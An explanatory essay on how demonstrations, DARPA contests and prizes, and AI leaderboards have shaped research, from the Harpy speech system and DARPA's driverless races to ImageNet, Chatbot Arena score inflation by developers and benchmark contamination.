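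In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified about how the company made the video. The car had followed a route that Tesla had mapped in detail beforehand, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers had taken over during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what it was possible to build, not what customers could buy in 2016. He was defending it as something like a feasibility proof. But viewers could not judge how near the technology was without knowing that the car depended on a prepared route.

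He gave this testimony in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla hit a highway barrier in 2018 while its Autopilot system was steering. Tesla settled the case in 2024. The video became evidence in an argument about what Tesla had led drivers to expect, but it does not explain the crash. Autopilot was a more limited system than the one shown, and investigators concluded that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

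### In defence of demos

Demos also show an idea to people who have no stake in it and would never read a technical paper. People can see that the Wi-Fi box in Jerusalem was monitoring an old man in his living room without understanding radar. The founder evidently expected people to object, because he told the audience that the system did not invade John's privacy.

A live demo can also fail where everyone can see it. Eckel and colleagues cite Tesla's 2019 Cybertruck launch, where a metal ball broke the supposedly bulletproof glass. But a public failure protects the audience only if somebody can recognise it. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with a sample answer that credited the wrong telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out the mistake, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.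 The same week, Microsoft demonstrated a chatbot in its search engine Bing that gave wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts. Hardly anybody noticed until an independent researcher checked them several days later, after the admiring reports had been published.

Presenters have less control over a demonstration when somebody else has a reason to make the machine fail. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Eckel and colleagues describe the match as an AI demonstration in the form of a competition. DeepMind had prepared for months and AlphaGo won four games, but Lee chose his own moves, and in the fourth game he found one the program could not handle.

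## Contests run by DARPA

An opponent like Lee Sedol is one check on a demonstrator. A sponsor that chooses the test is another, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has done this for more than fifty years. The American government founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, to keep new technology from surprising the country again. DARPA has no laboratories. Its programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years, pay universities and companies to do the research and can stop paying when the results disappoint them.

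DARPA has set targets or demonstration deadlines for researchers already under contract, scored competing teams on the same hidden test, and offered prizes to anyone who could do a particular job. All three raise the reward for visible success, but they differ in who chooses the test and how hard it is to pass without solving the problem.

### A target for machines that understand speech

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a machine that could follow anybody's speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that his advisers instead recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow it with another five-year project.

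Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main contractors. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, he explains that his group built several systems to throw away, each meant to teach them something about the next. Hearsay-I, from 1972, got 69 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, got 51 percent wrong but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy, first shown in September 1976, combined the best features of both. Before recognition began, a program compiled every sentence the grammar allowed into one large network of sounds. Harpy then traced paths through this network and at each step kept only those close to the best match so far.

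DARPA's speech programme aimed for a misunderstanding rate below 10 percent, using about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. The Harpy system knew 1,011 words, misunderstood 5 percent of requests for documents and needed roughly a tenth as many instructions. Reddy called the project one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. DARPA ended the programme anyway and did not fund the second five years.

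Accounts of the programme's end disagree. Roland writes that DARPA cut the money because the research missed its benchmarks, and the linguist Mark Liberman also writes that the agency regarded the programme as a failure. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* calls Harpy the winner of the challenge. Reddy had an interest in the matter, but he published figures to support his claim. The National Research Council gives the most convincing explanation: nobody had fully worked out at the start how to test the systems, so people could disagree about whether the same result met the target.

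The choice of grammar left a lot of room for disagreement, because a team could improve its score by restricting what people were allowed to say. Harpy could recognise only sentences that were already in its network. Reddy's group also built Hearsay-II, which they designed to handle speech that nobody had anticipated. Hearsay-II misunderstood 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's simple grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one.

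George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in the middle of the programme, asked what difference each project's success would make to national security and what its "midterm and final exams" were. In an interview published by DARPA (2007), he recalled a visitor telling him that his job was to hand over the money without asking questions. He gave AI researchers practical problems, such as recognising a Morse code operator by his touch on the key, and in return agreed to keep funding some basic research. Harpy had met a target set under earlier management, but that target assumed a computer running 100 million instructions a second and taking several seconds to process each second of speech, which would have been of little use to the navy in 1976.

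The programme's influence lasted longer than its funding. James Baker built Dragon as a student at Carnegie Mellon, which was working towards the programme's target. Dragon never came close to meeting the target, but it used a statistical method that works out which words are likely to follow one another. He and his wife Janet Baker took this approach to IBM, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 began selling a program that took dictation at normal speaking speed.

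### A vehicle that had to perform on schedule

DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a programme that cost about a billion dollars over ten years. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, doubted that anybody could predict what the research would be good for. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, sold it to Washington by promising specific military machines, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper expected the need to build these machines to drive the underlying research.

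One of the machines was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot that would find its own way across country. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it, and universities and other companies to develop the computer vision it would eventually need. Roland shows that DARPA added a public demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one in the plan, although some of the vision researchers did not get their contracts until 1986. Roland suggests that DARPA may have wanted something to show during the congressional budget hearings. Martin's engineers had no time for experimental parts and bought most of what they needed off the shelf.

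The vehicle was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high. At the May demonstration it followed a road near Denver for 1,016 metres in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. The rules let it drive without its camera for up to a quarter of the distance, and it used the camera for 870 metres. DARPA asked for 10 kilometres an hour that November, and then added a preview to each yearly demonstration.

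The problem turned out to be harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the low autumn sun glinting off polished pebbles all confused the vision system. No one program could follow every kind of road. The quickest assumed the ground was perfectly flat, another could handle hills but not curves, and one that could handle both ran too slowly on the onboard computers. An outside observer worried that deadlines were pushing Martin to use the flat-ground program as a shortcut. Another contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its makers could not test it in a car park.

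The university researchers were supposed to test their ideas on the same vehicle, but Martin needed it for rehearsals and made more than 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon feared that engineering and demos would displace the programme's scientific aims. His university persuaded DARPA to pay for a separate vehicle, a Chevrolet van called Navlab, which at first moved at ten centimetres a second. Few people were watching Navlab, so its researchers could try ideas that might fail.

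On 5 November 1987 the Autonomous Land Vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The next day a review panel visited the site, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon criticised the programme as "too much demo-driven". DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and cancelled the programme the following April. The army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer pointed out that it would be an easy target because it was large, slow and white.

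Roland concludes that "Instead of pulling technology, the original ALV stifled it". Lockheed Martin, the successor to Martin Marietta, says the project paved the way for revolutionary advances in unmanned vehicles. The company is advertising its own history, but the critics Roland cites were not neutral either, since several worked at the university that wanted a vehicle of its own. The project also had a success in the summer of 1987, when a team from Hughes Aircraft used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive by a robot that had planned its own route. The dates of the contracts and demonstrations are stronger evidence for Roland's view than the critics' opinions of the vehicle, because they don't depend on anyone's judgment.

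Targets did more damage in some parts of Strategic Computing than in others. By the end of the programme, its speech researchers had beaten the numerical goals in the original plan. They had more powerful computers and better statistics than Reddy's group, but they also faced a different kind of test.

### Pierce's complaint and the hidden test

That test was partly a response to a 1969 letter in which John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Laboratories, attacked the whole field of speech recognition. He accused its researchers of raising money by deceit and glamour and of producing no clear or certain knowledge. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a retrospective that borrows the title of Pierce's letter, summarises his technical argument. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot, because listeners constantly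 guess at what they have not heard. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need the intelligence and language of a native speaker. Furui writes that the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech research for several years.

Pierce was wrong about how much intelligence speech recognition needed, as the Bakers' dictation program showed. His complaint about deceit was harder to dismiss, because a sponsor who saw a recogniser handle a few well-chosen sentences could not tell how it would handle others. According to Liberman, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, got speech research going again in the mid-1980s by designing a programme in which researchers could not fool their sponsors in this way.

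Liberman called the design the common task method. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science*, calls it the "Common Task Framework" and defines it by three ingredients: public training data in which each example comes with its correct answer, competitors who all try to build a program that predicts the answers, and a referee who runs each program on test data that no competitor has seen and reports a score by a fixed rule.

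The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the speech recognition contests. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine replaced, left out or wrongly added, divided by the number of words the speaker said. It can be calculated without anyone judging whether the machine more or less understood the speaker. If someone says "turn right at the next light" and the machine types "turn write at next light", it has replaced one word and dropped another, which makes two errors in six words, a rate of 33 percent.

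The test data must stay hidden because a program could otherwise memorise the answers, or its makers could adjust it until it happened to do well on those sentences. The method also prevents entrants from choosing their own examples, as presenters can in a demonstration, because every program is tested on the same sentences, including the awkward ones.

A score also makes small improvements worth pursuing. Liberman observed that under this method error rates tend to fall by a roughly constant proportion each year, mostly through many minor advances. If the rate fell by 10 percent a year, for example, a 20 percent error rate would drop to 18 percent after one year and about 7 percent after ten. Nobody watching a demo would notice the first year's improvement, but a programme manager could show it to Congress and a student could publish it.

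Sharing the data let researchers compare their methods directly. According to the National Research Council, every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, and groups with no DARPA contract joined in, including AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory. Their reward was the result itself, since DARPA was not paying them.

The National Research Council warns that rapid copying may have narrowed the range of approaches. A researcher whose unusual idea would do worse for five years before it did better had little reason to enter it in a yearly test. Some participants compared the arrangement to primary school, with someone else repeatedly setting and marking their work. The evaluators' scores also set the direction of research, so qualities they didn't measure, such as whether a machine helped people do their jobs, tended to receive less attention.

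Donoho argues that the fields in which machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the method systematically. The pattern is real, but part of the explanation may be that people can set up a common task only where there is plenty of data and an agreed right answer, and machine learning works best on those problems. The history of speech recognition is better evidence because the same field tried working both with and without the method. The programme of the 1970s ended in an argument about whether it had worked, while under the later arrangement DARPA was still paying for speech research in the late 1990s. Today's public rankings of AI models descend from Wayne's arrangement, although many have dropped the hidden test or the neutral referee.

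### Races for driverless vehicles

In both of these arrangements, DARPA mostly paid people before they succeeded. For its Grand Challenge, a race for unmanned vehicles without remote control, it let almost anybody enter but offered money only to the winner. Congress had told the armed forces to aim for a third of their ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the usual contractors did not seem to be on track to meet that goal.

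| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Vehicles that qualified | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Vehicles that finished | None | 5, one of them over the time limit | 6 |
| Best result | Carnegie Mellon, about 7 miles | Stanford, just under 7 hours | Carnegie Mellon |

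DARPA gave the teams in the desert races their route, as a list of satellite positions, only about two hours before the start. In 2004 the best vehicle, a converted military truck called Sandstorm, went off the edge of a bend and got stuck. Eighteen months later, all but one of the 23 vehicles got further than Sandstorm had. Stanford's winning car used lasers to find smooth ground nearby, learned what that ground looked like on camera, and searched for similar-looking ground further ahead, which let it drive faster than it could have with lasers alone. The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added junctions, parking and moving traffic, including cars with human drivers.

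DARPA could tolerate failure more easily in the races than in Martin Marietta's demonstrations. A contractor with one vehicle and a congressional audience had to avoid risks, whereas in a field of 23 it did not matter if most of the vehicles broke down. When nobody finished in 2004, the agency doubled the prize. The teams paid for much of the work themselves. If all 23 had had an equal chance of winning in 2005, the prize would have been worth an average of about $87,000 to each, and the leading teams spent far more than that, relying on sponsors, university budgets and volunteers. For 2007 DARPA paid some of the teams up to $1 million each in advance, so the last race was partly an ordinary research programme.

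### From the races to the companies

Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009. He recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's team, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle in the desert races. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Urmson left to help found Aurora, which makes driverless lorries. Kyle Vogt, who as a student had worked on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team for the 2004 race, co-founded Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016.

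Equipment also passed from the contests to industry. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the desert races himself and decided that the vehicles needed better sensors. He built a spinning sensor with 64 lasers that measured distances in every direction. Most of the vehicles that finished the 2007 contest carried one, as did Google's early cars.

The driverless car industry might exist even without the races. In 1995 a car built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove from Munich to Denmark and back, mostly by itself and at motorway speeds. The same year, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle descended from Navlab steered itself for about 98 percent of a drive across the United States, while people worked the pedals. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the original Navlab van, led the university's teams in the desert races. DARPA's prize money therefore paid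 for the final stage of work that the agency had funded through ordinary contracts for twenty years. Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had been interested in driverless cars since he was a student and had the money to start without a race.

The technology of 1995 did not lead to a company like Waymo, partly because computers were slow and partly because nobody had a strong reason to combine sensors, maps and software into a vehicle that could drive for hours without help. The races provided that reason, and Google learned from them whom to hire. They probably brought the industry forward by some years and influenced who ran it, rather than creating it. Hall's sensor is more likely than the cars to owe its existence to the prize, because a loudspeaker maker had no other obvious reason to build one. Even this judgement rests on a handful of careers. Fuchs (2019), in slides on DARPA and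 the agencies modelled on it, notes that large-scale causal evaluation of this approach to research has remained elusive.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used prizes again in the AI Cyber Challenge, which it announced in 2023. Competitors built systems that had to find and repair security holes in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. A system had to prove that a flaw was real by supplying an input that triggered it, then fix the flaw without breaking the program. Repairing a flaw earned more points than finding one.

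Seven teams each won $2 million in the semifinal in August 2024. In the final a year later, their systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. Team Atlanta, a group from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori won $3 million and $1.5 million.

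The systems found about a third of the planted flaws in the semifinal and more than three-quarters in the final. The teams had improved their systems, but the language models inside them had also improved, and AI companies had not needed DARPA's prize to build those models. The challenge therefore provides little evidence about whether a prize can speed up the underlying capability. Its clearer contribution was to direct that capability towards repair and to require finalists to release their systems as open-source software.

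### Medals and money

The driverless races did not show whether teams came for the prize or the fame. An older series of contests offers a way to separate these motives. From 1839 to 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded medals and money for new farm machinery at its annual shows. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) compared the society's awards with inventors' entries and patents over that century.

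Societies tend to offer prizes in subjects that are already exciting, which would make prizes look effective even if they did nothing. But for part of the period, the society rotated its prizes among types of machine on a fixed schedule, so the timing of a prize didn't depend on whether inventors were already working on that machine. Brunt and colleagues found that prizes drew many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, especially under the rotation. They concluded that the prizes had not merely diverted inventors from other work, and that medals mattered more than money.

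A medal probably brought its winner sales worth more than the metal in it, since farmers could not easily test a reaping machine before buying it but could trust the society's judges. In the sum p × R + E − K, most of R came from customers. Similarly, after the Urban Challenge, the winners' reputations brought them jobs and investment worth far more than DARPA's cheques. A medal from an unknown judge, or for a skill that nobody wanted to buy, would presumably have helped much less.

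Medals also don't pay for the work done before a contest. An English machine maker had a workshop and a product to sell whether or not he won, but a small security company entering the AI Cyber Challenge needed engineers and computing power for two years before the final. DARPA gave seven small companies up to $1 million each at the start so they could afford to compete.

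## Leaderboards

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by test score or by users' votes. It stays open all year, unlike an English farm show, where a machine maker who missed the medal had to wait for the next show. In AI, almost anybody can compete on one. Few leaderboards pay prize money, but whoever comes first can cite the result in a paper, a job application or a sales pitch.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, in which a program identifies the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The best programs now get about 99.87 percent right, and researchers consider the problem solved.

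A test score is a good estimate of how a program will do on new examples of the same kind if the test examples are a large enough random sample and the program's makers have not used them to build it. A high score on MNIST does not show that a program can read a doctor's prescription.

### Why a ranking attracts work

In most sciences credit comes slowly, because reviewers take months over a paper and other scientists may take years to decide whether it mattered. With a leaderboard, a researcher can run the test and claim an advance on the same day. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that benchmarks also make it cheaper to take part in research, because a rich institution pays once to collect and label the data and others can then use it.

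Scores also let strangers compare their work. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) is based on interviews with researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. The older researchers remembered a small field where everybody knew each other, people showed toy programs, and the measure of success was "Oh my God it does that?" Around 2000 the field grew too large for word of mouth, and benchmarks replaced it.

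All of this favours scored work in the sum p × R + E − K. The reward R comes sooner, the cost K falls, and a researcher can judge her chance of success p from how much the last few entries improved on earlier ones.

Work on a quality that nobody scores gets none of these advantages. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from. These graphs showed when a method did well on little data, even if a rival overtook it with more. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reports that tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. A researcher who halves the data a method needs can still publish, but the standard table has no column for that improvement. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a conference paper on how the field rewards research, adds that reviewers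 tend to take size and complexity as signs of depth. They may then never seriously consider a simple idea that could be tested on a small model.

### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled by the objects they show, and researchers ran a yearly contest on it from 2010 to 2017. Each program learned from more than a million labelled pictures and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, over a hundred of which were breeds of dog. It had five guesses at each picture and made an error if none was right. The winners' error rates were about 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, and the next best entrant's was 26.2 percent.

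Koch and Peterson write that AlexNet was nearly identical to a network that Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics cards designed for video games. Most researchers had not expected this to work. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), many thought that deep networks needed too much computing power and lacked theoretical elegance. The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" around the approach. He thinks that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not accept it.

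The ImageNet contest influenced researchers in two ways. Its organisers chose the categories, and so led able researchers to spend years on tasks such as telling breeds of terrier apart. AlexNet's result also showed that large neural networks worked. Someone who took up neural networks in 2013 might not have cared about winning at ImageNet, but she trusted the contest's rules, so the result raised her estimate of p for many problems besides classifying photographs. Luck could not explain the result, because chance would move a score by only a fraction of a percentage point on a test of 100,000 pictures, and AlexNet led by eleven points.

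Neural networks would probably have spread without the contest. They were already improving speech recognition, and Koch and Peterson describe similar progress on other vision and language tests. The contest mainly influenced doubters, who found an eleven-point gap harder to dispute than a theory.

### Evidence that the field narrowed

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, using keywords to sort the papers into five approaches. Until 2012 the approaches took turns being popular, and each had its own strengths. Decision trees, for instance, were easy to explain, and support vector machines, popular from the mid-1990s, had mathematical guarantees. In 2013 the number of papers on deep learning rose sharply, while the number on the other approaches stayed about the same, so their share of the fast-growing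 field shrank.

They call the result a monoculture, after single-crop farming, and partly blame benchmarks. If researchers have to beat the best score to publish, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current leader's method. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power might bring smaller and smaller gains, "but at least you are guaranteed" something, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable.

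The paper counts are better evidence of the narrowing than of its cause. Deep learning also spread because it worked, and Koch and Peterson point to faster chips, larger datasets and money from companies such as Google and Facebook. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a closely related study, describes a self-reinforcing process in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, large networks excelled at it, and those networks were so hard to understand that it became difficult to judge them in any other way. If this is right, nobody can say how much of the narrowing was due to benchmarks alone.

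Koch and colleagues looked instead at which datasets researchers use to test their programs. They took their data from Papers With Code, a catalogue that volunteers and Facebook's AI researchers maintained, and examined 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging the mood of a text. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. For example, the coefficient is 0.60 if researchers use five datasets 59, 18, 11, 8 and 4 times.

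After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the same example, a rise that large could mean the most popular dataset's share grew from 49 to 59 percent. The increase was smaller and less certain in NLP.

Researchers also borrowed datasets made for other purposes. Only 7.49 percent of papers on generating images tested their programs on data made for that task, although researchers in most fields were creating many new datasets. Koch and colleagues suggest that a familiar dataset name makes a result look more legitimate. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets.

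Some of this concentration is healthy, since people cannot compare results without a common test, and few institutions can afford to label a million pictures. Volunteers' entries are uneven, and we cannot tell from a count of datasets what researchers would have worked on without the popular ones. Koch and colleagues suspect that the institutions behind the main benchmarks shape the field's agenda, but say that testing this was beyond the scope of their study.

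### What researchers say about rankings now

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) asked eight computer scientists how they use rankings of language models. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect them to compare their methods with the top-ranked models. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. All these groups use the same models and can see the same rankings, so the difference presumably comes from what reviewers in each specialty ask for. If so, leaderboards influence a field's research only when the people who judge its work pay attention to them.

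One NLP researcher instead looked for gaps in what the rankings covered, saying that "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". A ranking can therefore push people away from a crowded problem as well as attract them to it. This fits the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, in which a weaker competitor stays out of a race she would probably lose.

The paradox in the study's title is that participants distrusted rankings but used them anyway. However, only three of the eight described using a leaderboard to narrow their choice of model, and five had barely heard of leaderboards before the interview. Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Most were doctoral students, and recruitment began at a single Canadian university. The study is better evidence that habits differ between specialties than of how common each habit is.

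### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also raise its score without changing the direction of its research or improving anything for users. Critics of leaderboards often complain about gaming and the narrowing of research together, but the evidence for gaming is much more direct. Researchers can test whether a ranking can be gamed by entering the same system twice, but to judge whether it redirected a field, they have to guess what the field would have done without it.

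Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, did this on Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of language models. A visitor to the site types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula that was first used for ranking competitors in paired contests. If model A scores a and model B scores b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

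1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52 percent. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' or laboratories' models stood between them.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the score of the one it chose.

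Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a true score of 1,200, and publishes only the highest score. Because only some people vote, each measured score has a normally distributed random error with a standard error, or typical size, of 10 points. Each version has an even chance of scoring above 1,200, so the chance that none does is 1 in 1,024, and the published score is almost certain to be too high. Although every score is measured honestly, publishing only the highest overstates the true score by about 1.5 standard errors, or 15 points, on average. With 27 versions, the average excess is about 2 standard errors, or 20 points.

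Ten points is close to the real figure. The margins of error on the twin models were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if they are the usual 95 percent intervals. Two equal models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so chance could easily produce the 17-point gap.

Versions of a real model differ in quality, so testing many of them is partly a way to find the best one. In a second trial by Singh and colleagues, two different versions of one model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them, and some of that gap may have been a real difference in quality. How much a company gains in practice is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

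Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It also said that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new people vote, which is arithmetically sound. If the chosen version had 2,000 votes when the company picked it, the exaggeration falls by half after 2,000 new votes and to a tenth after 18,000. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The score is still most inflated just after a launch, when it gets the most attention from journalists and customers.

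In reply to an earlier statement by Arena, the programmer Simon Willison said that a company that can hide its bad results has a strong incentive to game the system, and that the public loses useful information about how well the company's models are doing. Collecting new votes also doesn't prevent a company from entering one model and releasing another. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the model people could download. The ordinary version ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

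Popular companies also collect more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received under 30 percent. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's rankings rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it gained little on other tasks. This shows what a company could do with the data, but not that any company did it. Several of the paper's writers work for Cohere, which competes on Chatbot Arena and had complained that its model appeared there too seldom. Their motives don't affect the result for the twin models, which anyone could repeat.

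### Training on the test

A cruder way to climb a ranking is to train a model on the test questions. Many benchmarks combine dozens of tests, so a developer might need to cheat on only some of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many, using existing tables of scores rather than training any models. They assumed that a model would get perfect marks on every test it was trained on and the same marks as before on the rest.

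The table shows how many tests the median model would need to come first. MMLU contains questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Tests in all | Needed if the ranking uses average score | Needed if it uses average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 22 |

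Average scores are easy to exploit because a large gain on one test can make up for small deficits on many others. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects, or 285 points in all. If it scores 50 percent on each of its six worst subjects, raising those scores to 100 percent adds 300 points and puts it first. Ranking models by win rate, the share of models that each one matches or beats on a test, makes this harder because a perfect score counts no more than a narrow win. A developer who cheats then has to get the model past its rivals on nearly every test.

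Most models start well behind, so the medians understate how easily the strong ones could cheat their way to the top. Three of the 22 models on MMLU could have got there by cheating on five subjects or fewer, although only about 1 percent of the thousands on BIG-Bench Hard could have done so with five tasks. These figures assume that cheating earns perfect marks, which makes it look easier than it is. Win rates also have a drawback, because a model's position can change when somebody adds or removes a competitor. Partly for that reason, the organisers of HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU scores, used plain averages for a newer ranking in 2025, although averages are easier to rig.

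### What an honest top score can hide

A score can mislead people even when the developer hasn't cheated. Suppose a ranking asks each question once, and two models both score 90 percent. The first always answers a question the same way, so it gets the same tenth of the questions wrong every time. The second makes random errors, with a one in ten chance of getting any question wrong. If the ranking asked each question five times and counted only those a model got right every time, the first model would still score 90 percent, but the second would score about 59 percent.

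Two models can rank equally on a leaderboard that tries each question once, even if one consistently fails the same questions and the other fails unpredictably. Customers can learn not to use the first model for the questions it gets wrong, but they would have to check every answer from the second. A developer that made the second model's errors as predictable as the first's would not move up the ranking.

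Benchmarks can also measure less than their names suggest. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that the makers of many highlighted benchmarks claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, but the questions are mostly about science, engineering and especially mathematics. It argues that these benchmarks do more for companies' market positioning than for science. A company whose model ranks first on one of them can then claim the best "reasoning" when its evidence is mainly about mathematics.

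### The case for leaderboards

The main argument for leaderboards is that people without a reputation can win. In 1987, in the first contest under DARPA's new rules for speech research, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the engineering company BBN entered a statistical one. One of the statistical system's builders recalled that linguists had dismissed this type of system as "dumb engineering". It won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined. A panel of linguists would probably have chosen differently. AlexNet came from one university laboratory and ran on two graphics cards. In biology, Google's DeepMind was a newcomer when it entered a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins, and its success led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

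Leaderboards also expose empty claims. Koch and Peterson write that before benchmarks, AI researchers attracted money with toy programs and bold forecasts, and nobody had an agreed way to check either. By the late 1980s the disappointment was so great that one speech researcher remembered "AI" becoming a dirty word. A public ranking helped to catch Meta because outsiders could compare the ranked model with the one Meta had released.

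In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He writes that they worked even though researchers put the test data on the internet, when statisticians would have locked it in a vault. The statistical objection to this practice is that thousands of people have tested their programs on the same few datasets, often with the answers available, so they should have fitted their programs to the quirks of those tests.

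Two experiments support him. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and his colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet by following the original procedure. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these than on the old pictures, but their order hardly changed. Hardt and Olawale Salaudeen built ImageNot, a dataset of similar size with quite different categories and noisier labels. When they trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The published accuracy was therefore a poor guide to performance on new pictures, but researchers could still use the ranking to choose a design.

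The size of the test is one reason for this. Most papers report results on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. If 1,000 programs each had a true accuracy of 75 percent, luck would raise the best score by only about 0.6 of a percentage point. Many advances on ImageNet were larger than that. Luck can raise the top score much more in rankings based on a few thousand votes or a few hundred questions.

Stable rankings of image programs are also weaker evidence about today's language models, because these learn from enormous collections of text that may contain the test questions. Open models appear to lag further behind the leaders on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that the choice of test now affects rankings as well as scores. It is also harder for an outsider to win than it was in 2012. DeepSeek, an outsider, caught up with the leaders, but it spent millions of dollars. An NLP researcher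 told Sadeghi and colleagues that reviewers sometimes ask why the researcher did not use a larger model, even though no university group could afford one.

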